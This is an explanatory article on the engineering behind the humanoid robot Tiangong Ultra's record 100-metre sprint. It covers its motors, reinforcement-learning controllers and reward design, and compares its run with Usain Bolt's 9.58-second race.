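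A robot with 2025-class joints lacks torque at 7 metres per second, and at 17 metres per second it would also lack joint speed. Han's increase in torque from 300 to 800 Nm addresses the lack of torque, and the faster joints that Guo and Tang describe address the lack of speed. Tiangong Ultra's hips very likely have a no-load speed well above 19 radians per second.

Spare torque also helps a robot stay upright. In simulation, at 5.5 metres per second, the Noetix robot recovered from every push. At 6.5, it recovered from only 56 percent of backward pushes and 72 percent of sideways ones. The researchers link these failures to the lack of spare torque. If Tiangong Ultra's motors were as close to their limits in the final, a small stumble could have ended its race.

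The battery also affects how fast the motors can turn, because a motor's no-load speed is proportional to its voltage, and a battery's voltage sags when the motors draw a large current. A sag of 10 percent would lower the Noetix motor's no-load speed to 17.2 radians per second, less than the hip needs at 17 metres per second. Tang's high-discharge battery is therefore a sensible choice for a sprinter. Capacity matters much less over 100 metres. Even if the robot drew 10 kilowatts for the whole race, it would use only 24 watt-hours, less than half of what a typical laptop battery holds.

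Tang also mentions a lower running posture, which reduces air resistance. Drag grows with the square of speed. Tiangong Ultra averaged 3.7 metres per second in the 2025 sprint, based on its unadjusted time of 26.9 seconds. With the drag area of an upright adult, about half a square metre, it would face about 4 newtons of drag at that speed and about 87 newtons at 17 metres per second. Overcoming the higher drag would take about 1.5 kilowatts, nearly the full power of one Noetix leg joint. However, a lower hip must turn faster for the same running speed.

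### Heavy legs and the slow start

The heavy legs that Guo blames for the slow early acceleration cost the robot more than their weight suggests, because the motors must speed them up and slow them down again on every stride. The resistance to this swinging is the moment of inertia, which for a small mass equals:

moment of inertia = mass × (distance from the hip)²

One kilogram at the foot, 0.9 metres from the hip, adds 0.81 kilogram-metres squared to the leg's moment of inertia about the hip. The same kilogram adds a quarter as much at the knee, halfway down, and about one eightieth as much ten centimetres from the hip. This is why Tang's team moved the heavy joints upwards. Robot builders often place the knee's motor high on the thigh and drive the knee through a rod or belt, though Tang did not say how X-Humanoid moved the joints.

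Leg weight only partly explains the slow start. A robot has to swing its legs faster to run faster, so heavy legs should be an even greater handicap at 15 metres per second than at 5. Yet Tiangong Ultra caught its rivals at high speed.

The choice of motors and gears could explain both a slow start and a high top speed. A joint geared for high speed has less torque at rest than one with the same motor and a higher gear ratio. A robot with such joints starts slowly but still has torque when a rival's joints are near their no-load speed. Bigger motors would also make the legs heavier. X-Humanoid has not published the data that would confirm this.

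### Honor's choices for Lightning

Honor designed Lightning's body for a much longer race. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, said after the April half-marathon that the company had modelled the robot on elite human athletes and given it 0.95-metre legs. Honor developed the structure and motors itself, and drew on its experience with phones to build a liquid-cooling system. Du said this system lets the robot run at a steady pace without a time limit.

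Longer legs reduce the joint speed a robot needs. At Lightning's reported peak of 14.5 metres per second, the hip would have to turn at 15.3 radians per second with the original legs and at 13.8 with the 1.05-metre legs it had in August. But longer legs are also harder to swing. Making a leg 10.5 percent longer raises its moment of inertia by about 22 percent if its weight stays the same and is spread in the same proportions. Honor's weight savings elsewhere would have offset some of this.

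Cooling is essential in a half-marathon. Another team told People's Daily, in a report on Huanqiu, that water and air cooling had brought its robot's main joints down from 70–80 °C to 60 °C. In a sprint, the motors have little time to overheat. If a motor produced two kilowatts of heat for eight seconds and all of it stayed in one kilogram of copper, the copper would warm by about 40 °C. A motor that starts cool can survive that without a cooling system, so engineers can drive it far beyond the power it could sustain for an hour. Lightning's cooling system may have been mostly extra weight over 100 metres, unless Honor removed or reduced it for the Games. It would have been more useful in the 1,500 metres and during days of repeated testing.

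### Motors, muscles and broken parts

Human muscles can only pull, so each joint needs opposing muscles to bend and straighten it. "An electric motor simply creates rotation," said Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid laboratory at KAIST, a South Korean technical university, in the Reuters analysis. Engineers can attach a motor directly at the joint, and it can drive the joint in both directions. Park Suhan, a robotics professor at Kwangwoon University in Seoul, thought Tiangong Ultra's gait reflected its motors' strengths more than an attempt to copy human sprinters.

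Muscles also lose force as they shorten faster, so human sprinters face a similar trade-off between force and speed. Their advantage is in their tendons, which stretch on landing and return some of the energy at push-off. A motor and gearbox have no such spring. The gearbox also makes the joint stiffer on impact, because it multiplies the motor's moment of inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio. A 20-to-1 gearbox multiplies it by 400. In 2025, X-Humanoid put ordinary running shoes on Tiangong Ultra to absorb some of the shock. It has not said whether the 2026 legs contain springs.

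Foot impacts probably contributed to the broken legs that Guo described from earlier in the robot's development. If a foot is on the ground for half of each step, the ground must push up with an average of twice the robot's weight during contact. For a 75-kilogram robot, that average is about 1,500 newtons, and the peak is higher.

The waists broke too. The waist connects the legs to the upper body, and each stride twists it one way and then the other. Huang and colleagues found that at speeds above about 4 metres per second, foot impacts made their robot's torso twist rapidly back and forth. Making a waist stronger usually means making it heavier, and X-Humanoid wanted less weight there. Its spokesperson Wei Jiaxing told CCTV in 2025 that extra weight makes the robot less agile, but too little stiffness makes it less stable. Neither Guo nor Tang has said whether the breakages led to the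 new waist.

Guo believes Tiangong Ultra could approach eight seconds before its hardware becomes a major limit, according to Open Magazine's *What's next for TianGong Ultra, the Chinese robot that outran Usain Bolt?* (2026), which cites Reuters. With the same 0.3-second delay and top speed of 17 metres per second, the robot would finish in 8.0 seconds if it accelerated at 4.7 metres per second squared instead of 3.5. Lighter legs would help it accelerate faster, and Guo told Baptista that future versions could weigh less.

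## How the robot was taught to run

Tiangong Ultra learned to run by trial and error in simulation, so its engineers did not write out the movements by hand. Each of the three running programs they brought to the Games was a trained controller that turned sensor readings into joint commands many times a second.

The program changed from race to race. The team may have started with the proven one and taken more risk in later rounds, though Baptista does not give the order. The new program that failed on the morning of the final was probably a fourth, so the winning run presumably used one of the original three, perhaps with new settings.

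### What X-Humanoid has disclosed

X-Humanoid has not published its sprint controller or described how it trained the controller. The most specific training figures are for the April 2026 half-marathon. Xu Zhiyuan, who leads motion control at the company, told People's Daily, in a report on Huanqiu, that more than ten thousand virtual robots had run for a total of 27,300 hours across 100,000 rounds of adjustment. The total is about three years of running, or less than three hours per robot.

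For the Games, the company started from the motion-control and navigation functions of Huisi Kaiwu, its general software platform for robots, and adapted the algorithms to high speed, according to 新京报. It then tuned them for fast acceleration in the 100 metres and for fast running through bends in the 400 and 1,500 metres.

X-Humanoid has also released TienKung-Lab, open code for training its general-purpose robots to walk and run. The code rewards a robot for moving like a human and stepping in a regular rhythm. It gives some idea of the company's methods, but it is not the racing software.

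Other groups have published running controllers in much more detail. The 1.8-metre Noetix robot is again the closest match to Tiangong Ultra.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. For running, engineers build a physics simulation of the robot and run thousands of copies at once. Many times a second, each copy's controller receives simulated sensor readings and sends out joint commands. The simulator calculates how the robot moves, and a formula scores the result. After a short stretch of simulation, an algorithm changes the controller slightly so that commands that led to higher scores than expected become more likely. The simulated robots fall almost immediately at first, but they can run after thousands of these updates.

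Huang and colleagues trained the Noetix controller on 32,768 simulated robots at a time, using eight gaming graphics cards. Training took 10,000 updates and about 15 hours. If each robot ran for half a second between updates, a common setting, the robots ran for about 45,000 simulated hours in total. Xu's 27,300 hours is therefore an ordinary amount of practice for a running robot.

In *SPRINT*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sprint controller even more quickly, in 6.5 hours on a single card, for the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. With training this fast, X-Humanoid's engineers could have trained a new program overnight between the semifinal and the final.

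The Noetix controller works at 50 commands per second. Each time, it receives 63 numbers:

- the commanded velocity and type of movement (7 numbers)
- the torso's rotation and tilt, from a motion sensor (5)
- the angle and speed of each of the 17 joints (34)
- its own previous command to each joint (17)

It sends back 17 target angles, one per joint. A simpler program then sets each motor's torque:

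torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

The joint often doesn't reach its target angle. The controller can set a target far beyond the current angle to make the joint push hard, then replace that target a fiftieth of a second later.

The 63 numbers don't include the robot's actual speed, which is hard to measure from on board, so the controller has to infer it from the last ten sets of readings, covering 0.2 seconds. A second network, used only in training, estimates how much reward to expect and receives the true speed and the foot contacts from the simulator. When Wei and colleagues withheld this extra information from their own second network, top speed in simulation fell from 5.96 to 5.46 metres per second.

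Xu said that a robot running at nearly the speed of a professional athlete has very little time for perception and decisions. X-Humanoid has not said how often Tiangong Ultra's controller sends commands. If it sent 50 per second, the robot would have moved 23 centimetres between commands at its average speed in the final, and 34 centimetres at 17 metres per second. The robot took more than 50 steps in the heat, or roughly six per second, so the controller would have sent about eight commands per step.

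### What the reward pays for

Huang and colleagues combined three kinds of score:

reward = 0.8 × (task + penalties) + 0.2 × style

The task score mostly rewards matching the commanded velocity and moving in the right direction, with a bonus for forward speed. The penalties discourage behaviour that would strain or endanger a real robot, such as pushing joints to their limits, using too much power, changing commands abruptly, sliding the feet or placing them less than 20 centimetres apart.

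The style score measures how closely the robot's movements resemble a person's. The researchers took 268 seconds of motion capture of people standing, turning, walking and running, and adapted it to the robot's body. They then trained further networks, called discriminators, to tell these recordings from the robot's own movements. The score is higher when the two are harder to tell apart.

Small mistakes in such a formula can produce strange results. When the style score could go below zero, the controller learned to end its runs early, because a fallen robot stopped losing points. The researchers changed the formula so that the score was never negative. In another test, they used one discriminator for all four types of movement. The robot was told to turn on the spot at 0.6 radians per second, but it turned at only 0.08 and kept both feet on the ground 97 percent of the time. Standing still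 resembled one of the human recordings well enough, and the remaining reward for turning was too weak to teach the robot to step. Using a separate discriminator for each type of movement solved the problem.

### Rewarding the direction of travel

Controllers for walking robots are usually rewarded in training for matching a commanded turn rate, which a gyroscope in the torso can measure. This fails in a sprint because the footfalls twist the torso back and forth, so the turn rate changes rapidly and the controller loses reward even when the robot is running straight. Training can then unintentionally teach the robot to slow down or stop turning, because either can earn more reward.

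Huang and colleagues instead rewarded the direction in which the whole body travels. This changes slowly, because the sideways pushes from the left and right feet largely cancel out over a full stride. With their settings, the reward is:

error = 1 − cos(angle between direction of travel and target direction)

heading reward = exp(−error ÷ 0.49) − 0.1 × error

A robot moving exactly in the target direction earns a reward of 1. At 10 degrees off it earns 0.97, at 45 degrees 0.52 and at 90 degrees 0.03. The exponential part is almost flat when the robot is heading the wrong way, so early in training it gives little indication of how to improve. The second part rises steadily as the robot's direction gets closer to the target.

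The researchers compared the two rewards in simulation by commanding a turn at 6.5 metres per second that should have had a radius of 18.6 metres. With the controller trained on direction of travel, the robot ran a circle with a radius of 24.2 metres and leaned more than 13 degrees into the turn, although the reward included no term for leaning. With the controller trained on turn rate, it stayed nearly upright and ran a circle with a radius of 146.7 metres.

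On a straight track, the benefit is that the robot can let its torso twist without losing reward. In the longer races it also has to turn. Huang and colleagues wrote that published demonstrations lacked high-speed turning, but Tiangong Ultra had already averaged about 10.5 metres per second over 400 metres on an oval. X-Humanoid must have found a way to handle bends at speed, whether or not it used a similar reward.

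### How much the network matters

Huang and colleagues also tested different ways of processing the recent sensor readings. The simplest network, which received them as one long list, levelled off at about 6 metres per second in simulation. Four other designs that extracted patterns over time all reached the commanded speed of 6.5, even though training had only gone up to 5.5.

The four designs differed much more in the turn. A network with attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the most informative moments, produced the 24.2-metre circle. Two older designs with a running memory, LSTM and GRU, produced circles 1.8 and 2.2 times as large, and the robot with the fourth design fell.

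Several designs would probably work for a straight sprint. The researchers credit straight-line speed mostly to the reward and to a curriculum that gradually raises the commanded speed. Wei and colleagues also found the curriculum essential. Without it, their robot's top speed in simulation fell from 5.96 to 4.48 metres per second. Controllers of this kind are also tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of adjustable numbers. The Noetix controller has about 472,000.

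### From simulation to the track

No simulation matches a real robot exactly, so engineers usually vary the simulated physics during training. The controller then has to cope with a range of robots and surfaces that, with luck, includes the real ones. Huang and colleagues varied friction and motor behaviour, changed the simulated robot's mass by up to 5 kilograms and shifted its centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres. They also delayed commands by up to 20 milliseconds and shoved the robot every 5 to 10 seconds. The trained controller then ran on the physical robot with no further training.

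This sim-to-real transfer can be very accurate. When commanded to run at 6 metres per second, Wei and colleagues' G1 ran at 5.96 in simulation and 5.91 in reality. Over six commanded speeds, the simulated and real speeds differed by an average of 0.04 metres per second.

The program that failed on the morning of the final shows how much harder this gets near a robot's limits. Baptista does not report the cause. The competition surface may have been more slippery or springy than the test site's, or the program may have suited one robot better than another. With motors near their torque limits, even a small mismatch can cause a fall.

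A controller trained on slippery floors and weak motors tends to run cautiously. Engineers can get more speed by training it on a narrower range of conditions, but it will then handle fewer unexpected ones. X-Humanoid's two faster and less proven programs may have differed from the safe one in this way, though the company has not said so.

Differences between individual robots were evidently manageable by the evening. A Xinhua interview on 千龙网 identifies Gao Dawei as an engineer for Tianxiao Team's Tiangong Ultra, so the robot that finished a hundredth of a second behind the winner was almost certainly the same model.

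### Why published robots are slower

Published controllers are well short of the speeds in Beijing. In *Chasing Autonomy*, a 2026 Caltech paper, Olkin, Compton and colleagues ran a Unitree G1 at 3.3 metres per second. They used optimisation to turn a single human running stride into repeatable strides that the robot could physically perform, at speeds from 1.2 to 3.6 metres per second. Wei and colleagues used five clips of human movement totalling 14 seconds. The fastest clip showed a run at 3.4 metres per second, and their software extended the pattern to 6 metres per second.

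| Work | Robot | Speed on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Olkin and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 3.3 m/s, top speed |
| Huang and colleagues | Noetix, 1.36 m | 4.55 m/s, average over 100 m |
| Wei and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 5.91 m/s, at a command of 6 m/s |
| Huang and colleagues | Noetix, 1.8 m | 7.14 m/s, average over 100 m |
| X-Humanoid, final | Tiangong Ultra | 11.6 m/s, average over 100 m |

All three research teams used the same basic method. Their controllers set target joint angles 50 times per second and were trained with human reference motions and randomised physics. Much of the speed gap between their robots and Tiangong Ultra is probably due to motors. Huang and colleagues trained both of their robots the same way, and both reached their torque limits, but the larger one ran 100 metres in 14 seconds while the smaller one, which has weaker motors, took 22.

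Software still matters. Huanqiu reported that many teams in the April half-marathon entered the same model of robot and got very different results. The two G1 results also differ by a factor of almost two, but that comparison is unfair to the Caltech team, which aimed for precise control and did not train its robot for speeds much above 3.7 metres per second.

Researchers generally want one controller that can do many things. The Noetix controller also stands, walks and turns on the spot, and part of its reward is for looking human. A sprint team needs only one kind of movement and can break robots to get it. *GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which extended a walking controller to running, notes that the models behind running demonstrations are often unavailable and may work only in a narrow range of speeds. It adds that rewards which make walking stable can suppress running. X-Humanoid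 may have undisclosed training methods, but stronger motors and a narrower goal could explain most of its lead.

### Holding a lane without a driver

A running controller follows commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turn rate, and it doesn't need data on where the track is. A person gives these commands with a joystick under remote control, but a second program has to supply them when the robot runs autonomously.

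Olkin and colleagues describe a simple version. Their robot scanned its surroundings with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and estimated its position and heading ten times a second. A short calculation then produced the corrections:

turn rate = gain × (target heading − current heading)

sideways speed = gain × (target position − current position)

The robot ran more than 250 metres outdoors in this way, although a person still set its forward speed by remote control. With a more complex planner, it dodged obstacles at about 2 metres per second.

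Staying in lane is harder at sprinting speed. In a lane 1.22 metres wide, a constant heading error of 0.35 degrees would carry a robot from the middle of the lane to its edge over 100 metres. Suppose a robot starts in the middle, 2 degrees off, and corrects only its heading, with the gain of 0.5 per second that Huang and colleagues used in training. Before straightening out, it would drift about 23 centimetres sideways at 3.3 metres per second and about 80 centimetres at 11.6 metres per second, enough to leave its lane. A sprinting robot therefore needs either to correct its sideways position as well or to react faster.

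Ten position updates per second could still be enough on a straight. At Tiangong Ultra's average speed, a robot travels 1.16 metres between updates, and a 1-degree heading error would move it only 2 centimetres sideways over that distance.

X-Humanoid has not disclosed how Tiangong Ultra navigated in 2026. If it still relied on cameras, as in 2025, it could have used the painted lines to measure both its heading and its distance from the middle of the lane. Engineers adjusted its navigation between races, which suggests that staying in lane at the new speeds still needed work.

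### Raised arms and other odd gaits

Tiangong Omni, X-Humanoid's smaller runner, won the 400 metres in its class with an unusual running style, leaning forward with both hands near its face. Chinese viewers compared it to a shy person hiding. Xinhua's *Tien Kung Omni wins 400m race with a viral "shy run"* (2026) reports that developers had not programmed this style, which came from reinforcement learning in simulation.

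The engineers originally designed the gait around a human arm swing, Han Gang told Global Times (*Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'*, 2026). Over repeated training, the robot settled into a different posture. Han explained that fast arm swings put a heavy load on the shoulder joints, heat them up and use energy that the robot needs to finish 400 metres.

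Folding the arm brings its weight closer to the shoulder, so the motor needs less torque to swing it. If folding cuts the weight's average distance from the shoulder by a third, the arm's moment of inertia falls by more than half. Human sprinters bend their elbows for the same reason.

Still, the engineers helped shape the posture. A training algorithm can account for heat in the shoulders only if engineers include it in the simulation or penalise something related, such as torque or power. Han's team chose the rewards, and raising the arms was a good way to earn them. Han's remark that the posture is "more comfortable" for the robot is best read as meaning that it reduces the load on the motors.

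Running like a human may even make a robot slightly slower. When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for following human motion, their robot's top speed in simulation rose from 5.96 to 6.06 metres per second, but its movements became far less natural. The same proportional gain would take about 0.14 seconds off an 8.64-second run. Their robot is much smaller and slower than Tiangong Ultra, though, so the size of the effect may differ.

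Developers also have little human motion to copy at these speeds, since no person has run at 17 metres per second. Huang and colleagues found that as they pushed their robot to run faster, it moved less like the human recordings, lowering its body and exaggerating its arm swings. Tiangong Ultra's low posture may have emerged from training in the same way, and the lower air resistance that Tang mentions may be a side benefit.

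### Why a fast runner need not learn to stop

A sprinter's time doesn't depend on what happens after the finish line. If engineers reward a controller only for speed and balance over 100 metres, and end each simulated run there, the controller gets no training in braking. Its commands for braking are then unreliable, even if it controls the sprint well.

Telling such a robot to stop may not help. The Noetix controller earns reward for matching a commanded speed, and the reward shrinks rapidly as the error grows. If the formula has the same shape as the team's turn-rate reward, an error of half a metre per second earns 37 percent of the maximum, an error of 1 metre per second earns 2 percent, and an error of 2 earns almost nothing. A robot told to stop while running at 10 metres per second therefore gains almost no reward by slowing to 8. By slowing, it also risks a fall, which would end the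 run and lose it all later reward.

Wei and colleagues avoided sudden jumps by changing the commanded speed gradually, so that it always stayed close to the robot's current speed. Engineers could teach braking in the same way, but other parts of a sprint reward can work against it. Wei's team penalised any backward lean of the torso because a runner needs to lean forward to accelerate, but it needs to lean back to brake hard.

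X-Humanoid could have trained a separate braking controller and switched to it at the finish line. That would have required more training, a reliable way to detect the line and a safe handover at full speed, and it would not have improved the robot's time. The company has not said whether Tiangong Ultra had such a controller. When Xinhua asked about the collisions after the final, Gao said only that the team had accepted a compromise to get the most performance out of the robot.

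## The run compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds

Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.57 metres per second in the final, including the time it stood still after the signal. Usain Bolt averaged 10.44 metres per second in Berlin. The 0.94 seconds between their times is a large margin in sprinting. Tyson Gay finished second in Berlin, 0.13 seconds behind Bolt. Bolt was running at about 12 metres per second near the end, so in a side-by-side race he would have had about 11 metres left when the robot reached the line.

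According to *Sprinting with prosthetic versus biological legs*, the fastest non-amputee sprinter in treadmill tests reached 11.72 metres per second. Tiangong Ultra's average speed over 100 metres, including its standing start, was almost as high as that sprinter's top speed.

Bolt also had a tailwind of 0.9 metres per second in Berlin, while the robot ran indoors. Lindstrom (2009), in Track & Field News, cites a reference book that estimates Bolt's run at 9.63 seconds in still air. On that basis, the robot's margin grows from 0.94 to 0.99 seconds in the final and from 0.19 to 0.24 seconds in the heat. Bolt told reporters in Berlin that 9.4 seconds was probably the limit for the event, and the robot ran 0.01 seconds faster than that in its heat.

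### Bolt's race in sections

The best data on Bolt's run come from the German Athletics Federation's *Biomechanical analyses of selected events at the 12th IAAF World Championships*. The federation's researchers timed every 20 metres of the final and counted the steps. The first row includes Bolt's reaction time of 0.146 seconds.

| Section | Time | Average speed | Step length | Steps per second |
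|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 2.89 s | 6.92 m/s | 1.78 m | 3.89 |
| 20–40 m | 1.75 s | 11.43 m/s | 2.52 m | 4.54 |
| 40–60 m | 1.67 s | 11.98 m/s | 2.67 m | 4.49 |
| 60–80 m | 1.61 s | 12.42 m/s | 2.77 m | 4.49 |
| 80–100 m | 1.66 s | 12.05 m/s | 2.85 m | 4.23 |

Marathon Handbook gives 12.42 metres per second as Bolt's peak, but that is his average speed between 60 and 80 metres. A laser behind the runners measured a peak of 12.27 metres per second at about 65 metres, according to Lindstrom. A peak can't be lower than an average that includes it, so one of the measurements must be slightly wrong. The laser's split times could be wrong by up to 0.02 seconds, which is enough to explain the difference.

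No such splits are known for Tiangong Ultra, so its race has to be reconstructed from the finishing times, the video of the heat and Guo's figure for the top speed.

### Blocks against a standing start

Bolt won the start easily. Starting blocks give a sprinter something to push against horizontally, and they let the body begin in a deep forward lean. The lean is essential for fast acceleration. If an upright runner pushes off too hard, the feet shoot forward from under the body and the runner tips over backwards. In a simple model, the lean sets the highest acceleration a runner can sustain:

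acceleration = 9.8 m/s² × tan(lean from vertical)

A forward lean of 11 degrees allows an acceleration of about 1.9 metres per second squared, and a lean of 45 degrees allows 9.8. Tiangong Ultra starts upright, so it has to lean forward before it can accelerate hard. Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist at Brigham Young University who works with USA Track and Field, told Reuters in the analysis on AsiaOne that robots could get "a lot faster" with starting blocks.

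Hunter estimates that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds before the robot. Reuters does not say which race Hunter meant, but it is very unlikely to have been the final. Bolt would have passed five metres after about 1.3 seconds, so the robot would have passed it after about 3.2 seconds. In the final, that would have left 5.4 seconds for the other 95 metres, an average of about 17.5 metres per second. This is higher than the robot's reported top speed of about 17 metres per second, and the robot would still have been accelerating for part of those 95 metres.

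The estimate fits the heat of 22 August better, because the robot stood still for almost a second before running. Without this wait, it covered the 100 metres in roughly 8.4 seconds, while Bolt took 9.43 seconds after reacting to the gun. Tiangong Ultra's running time on the opening day was therefore about a second shorter than Bolt's, although the official margin was only 0.19 seconds.

### A speed curve for both runners

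A simple formula describes how a sprinter's speed builds up:

speed = V × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here V is the speed the runner would eventually approach, t is the time since the runner began to move, and τ (tau) shows how slowly the speed builds. After τ seconds, the runner has reached 63 percent of V. The formula follows from assuming a constant driving force and a resistance that grows in proportion to speed. Adding up the speed over time gives the distance:

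distance = V × (t − τ × (1 − e^(−t/τ)))

The curve matches Bolt's measured splits to within about 0.02 seconds when V is 12.2 metres per second and τ is 1.24 seconds. The value of V comes from a physics model of the Berlin run reported in Popular Science's *The Physics Of Usain Bolt’s Record-Breaking Sprint*. With that V and Bolt's measured reaction time, this τ gives his finishing time.

If Tiangong Ultra's V is 17 metres per second and it took 0.4 seconds to start moving in the final, it had 8.24 seconds to run 100 metres. That requires a τ of 2.44 seconds, twice Bolt's. The 0.4-second delay is an assumption, since nobody has published the real figure. With these values, the robot would have crossed the line at 16.4 metres per second, still speeding up slightly.

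| Distance | Bolt, measured | Bolt, curve | Tiangong Ultra, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | not published | 1.31 s | 1.70 s |
| 10 m | 1.89 s | 1.90 s | 2.32 s |
| 20 m | 2.89 s | 2.89 s | 3.26 s |
| 50 m | 5.47 s | 5.47 s | 5.48 s |
| 80 m | 7.92 s | 7.94 s | 7.41 s |
| 100 m | 9.58 s | 9.58 s | 8.64 s |

On this curve, the robot trails Bolt by about 0.4 seconds early on and draws level at 50 metres. It gains its whole lead in the second half, which it runs in 3.16 seconds to Bolt's 4.11.

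The curve is least accurate over the first few metres. For the heat, with a wait of 0.95 seconds and the same V, it puts the robot at five metres about one second after Bolt, rather than almost two. The formula also makes acceleration highest at the start. For Tiangong Ultra in the final, this would be 7 metres per second squared, which needs a lean of about 35 degrees, and an upright robot with heavy legs can't start that way.

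Hunter's figure is probably too high, though. If the robot took 3.2 seconds to cover the first five metres of its 9.39-second heat, it ran the other 95 in 6.2 seconds. With a top speed of 17 metres per second, it would have had to accelerate at almost 8 metres per second squared from the five-metre mark until it reached top speed. That doesn't match Guo's description of a robot that accelerates slowly at first and keeps building speed later. If the robot accelerated steadily to 17 metres per second, the gap at five metres in the heat would be about 1.4 seconds, which is perhaps the most believable of the three figures.

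The end of the curve is less sensitive to such details. Changing the assumed delay to 0.2 or 0.6 seconds moves the finishing speed only to 16.3 or 16.6 metres per second. The top speed, V, matters more. A V of 15 is hard to believe because the robot started slowly, and it would have needed an initial acceleration of 9.5 metres per second squared, close to the 9.9 that the curve gives for Bolt out of the blocks.

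### Step length and cadence

Bolt took 40.92 steps in Berlin, averaging 2.44 metres per step and, excluding his reaction time, 4.3 steps per second. Reuters counted more than 50 steps for Tiangong Ultra in its heat, so its average step was shorter than 2 metres. It took about six steps per second once it was moving.

Bolt is an unusual comparison because he is 1.96 metres tall and takes very long steps. In the same final, Gay took 46 steps and Daniel Bailey, who came fourth, took 48. The robot's steps were only a little shorter than Bailey's, but its cadence stands out much more. The highest cadence the German researchers recorded over a 20-metre section for any of the sprinters they analysed was Bailey's 5.22 steps per second.

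Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, told Reuters that short steps may help the robots keep their balance, and that they would fall if their stride became too wide. Some steps may still have been long, despite the low average. If the robot kept a steady six steps per second, its steps must have been about 2.7 metres long at 16.4 metres per second, nearly as long as Bolt's last ones. If its steps stayed short, its cadence must have risen well above six per second by the end. A step count from video of the last 20 metres would show which happened, but no one has published one.

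### What limits human top speed

In *Faster top running speeds are achieved with greater ground forces* (2000), the biomechanist Peter Weyand and colleagues compared 33 people whose top speeds ranged from 6.2 to 11.1 metres per second, using a treadmill that measured the force of each footfall. The faster runners pushed harder on the ground. Relative to body weight, the average force was 1.26 times greater at 11.1 metres per second than at 6.2. The time runners took to swing a leg forward for the next step hardly differed between the slow and the fast.

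The reason is that a runner can't fall or rise indefinitely. Averaged over a whole step, the upward force from the ground has to equal body weight, but the foot is on the ground for only part of the step. It has to make up for the time in the air:

average force during contact ÷ body weight = step time ÷ contact time

Contact time is the distance the body travels while the foot is down, divided by speed. Putting this into the first equation gives the formula that *Sprinting with prosthetic versus biological legs* uses:

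speed = (average force ÷ body weight) × contact length × steps per second

*'Whip from the hip'*, a study of thigh motion in runners, puts the contact length at roughly one leg length. A runner therefore can't stretch it much, so at higher speeds each foot spends less time on the ground.

*The biological limits to running speed are imposed from the ground up* (Weyand, Sandell and colleagues, 2010) examines whether people's top speed is limited by their strength or by the time they have to push on the ground. Seven athletes ran forwards, ran backwards and hopped on one leg, each up to their top speed. They pushed down with an average of 2.71 times their body weight when hopping and 2.08 times when running forwards, so their legs were evidently strong enough to push harder than they did in a sprint. But each hop kept the foot on the ground for 0.160 seconds, compared with 0.108 for each running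 step. Backward running was much slower than forward running, yet the shortest contacts were almost the same, at 0.116 seconds backwards and 0.110 forwards.

The researchers concluded that the minimum time needed to apply a large force limits sprinters. Muscle fibres take time to contract, so a leg leaves the ground before it can push with full force. A 2026 review, *Pioneers and paradigms in sprint science*, still treats ground force as the main factor in top speed. It adds that the fastest runners apply more of the force in the first half of each contact, rather than bouncing like simple springs.

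Air resistance is a weaker explanation for Bolt's limit. Air drag on an upright adult moving at 12.2 metres per second is only about 45 newtons. Physics Today's *The physics of Usain Bolt’s world record sprint* (2013) reports that, in the physics model of the Berlin run, only 8 percent of Bolt's mechanical energy went into movement and the rest went into overcoming drag. Popular Science gives the average driving force as 815.8 newtons, which the resistance would have to match at a steady top speed. Most of the model's "drag" must therefore represent other losses, such as the energy a runner loses at each footfall.

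### Why motors can go beyond this limit

The comparison below applies the same formula to Bolt and Tiangong Ultra. It assumes legs of 1 metre for Bolt and 0.9 metres for the robot, contact lengths equal to leg length, and a steady six steps per second for the robot.

| At or near top speed | Bolt | Tiangong Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 12.27 m/s | 16.4 m/s |
| Steps per second | 4.49 | 6 |
| Time on the ground per step | 0.081 s | 0.055 s |
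| Average force during contact | 2.7 × body weight | 3.0 × body weight |
| Time to swing a leg forward | 0.36 s | 0.28 s |

The robot needs only about a tenth more force relative to its weight than Bolt, but it has to deliver that force in two-thirds of the time. It also swings its legs forward in about three-quarters of Bolt's time, although swing time barely differed between slow and fast runners in Weyand's tests. By these estimates, Tiangong Ultra reaches its speed mostly by stepping faster, unlike a good human sprinter, who mostly pushes harder.

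Motors make this possible because their torque follows the electric current, which the electronics can change within a few thousandths of a second. A muscle needs a large part of the contact time to build up its force. Motors have limits too, but engineers can change those limits by fitting different gears, batteries or motors, whereas sprinters can only train the muscles they have.

A foot contact of 0.055 seconds gives the robot almost no time to correct a bad landing before the foot leaves the ground. If its controller sends 50 commands per second, as several published running controllers do, it can send at most three while a foot is down.

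In 2010, Weyand's team also estimated how fast people could run if their muscles contracted quickly enough to use the full hopping force in a sprint. Matthew Bundle, one of the researchers, put the speed at 35 to 40 miles per hour (15.6 to 17.9 metres per second) and possibly more, according to a news release from SMU, the Texas university where Weyand worked. Tiangong Ultra's reported top speed falls within this range. The match may be partly luck, because the robot's legs differ from human legs in more than how quickly they produce force, but it fits the idea that human-sized legs can run much faster if they apply force more quickly.

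### How much fatigue matters

Bundle, now at the University of Montana, told Reuters in August 2026 that even world-class sprinters tire and slow down in the last 20 metres, but the robot does not appear to. In the video of the heat, Tiangong Ultra held its highest speed until the end.

Fatigue slowed Bolt only slightly over 100 metres. Over the last 20 metres, his steps became slightly longer, but his cadence dropped from 4.49 to 4.23 steps per second and his speed fell by 3 percent. If he had run those 20 metres as fast as the 20 before, he would have finished in 9.53 seconds. Fatigue therefore accounts for only about 0.05 seconds of the 0.94-second gap between him and the robot. Nearly all of the rest comes from the robot's higher top speed, minus the time it lost at the start.

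Endurance matters much more over longer distances. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) lists the human records next to Tiangong Ultra's other wins at the Games.

| Distance | Tiangong Ultra | Human record | Robot's average speed | Human average speed | Robot's time is shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s | 10% |
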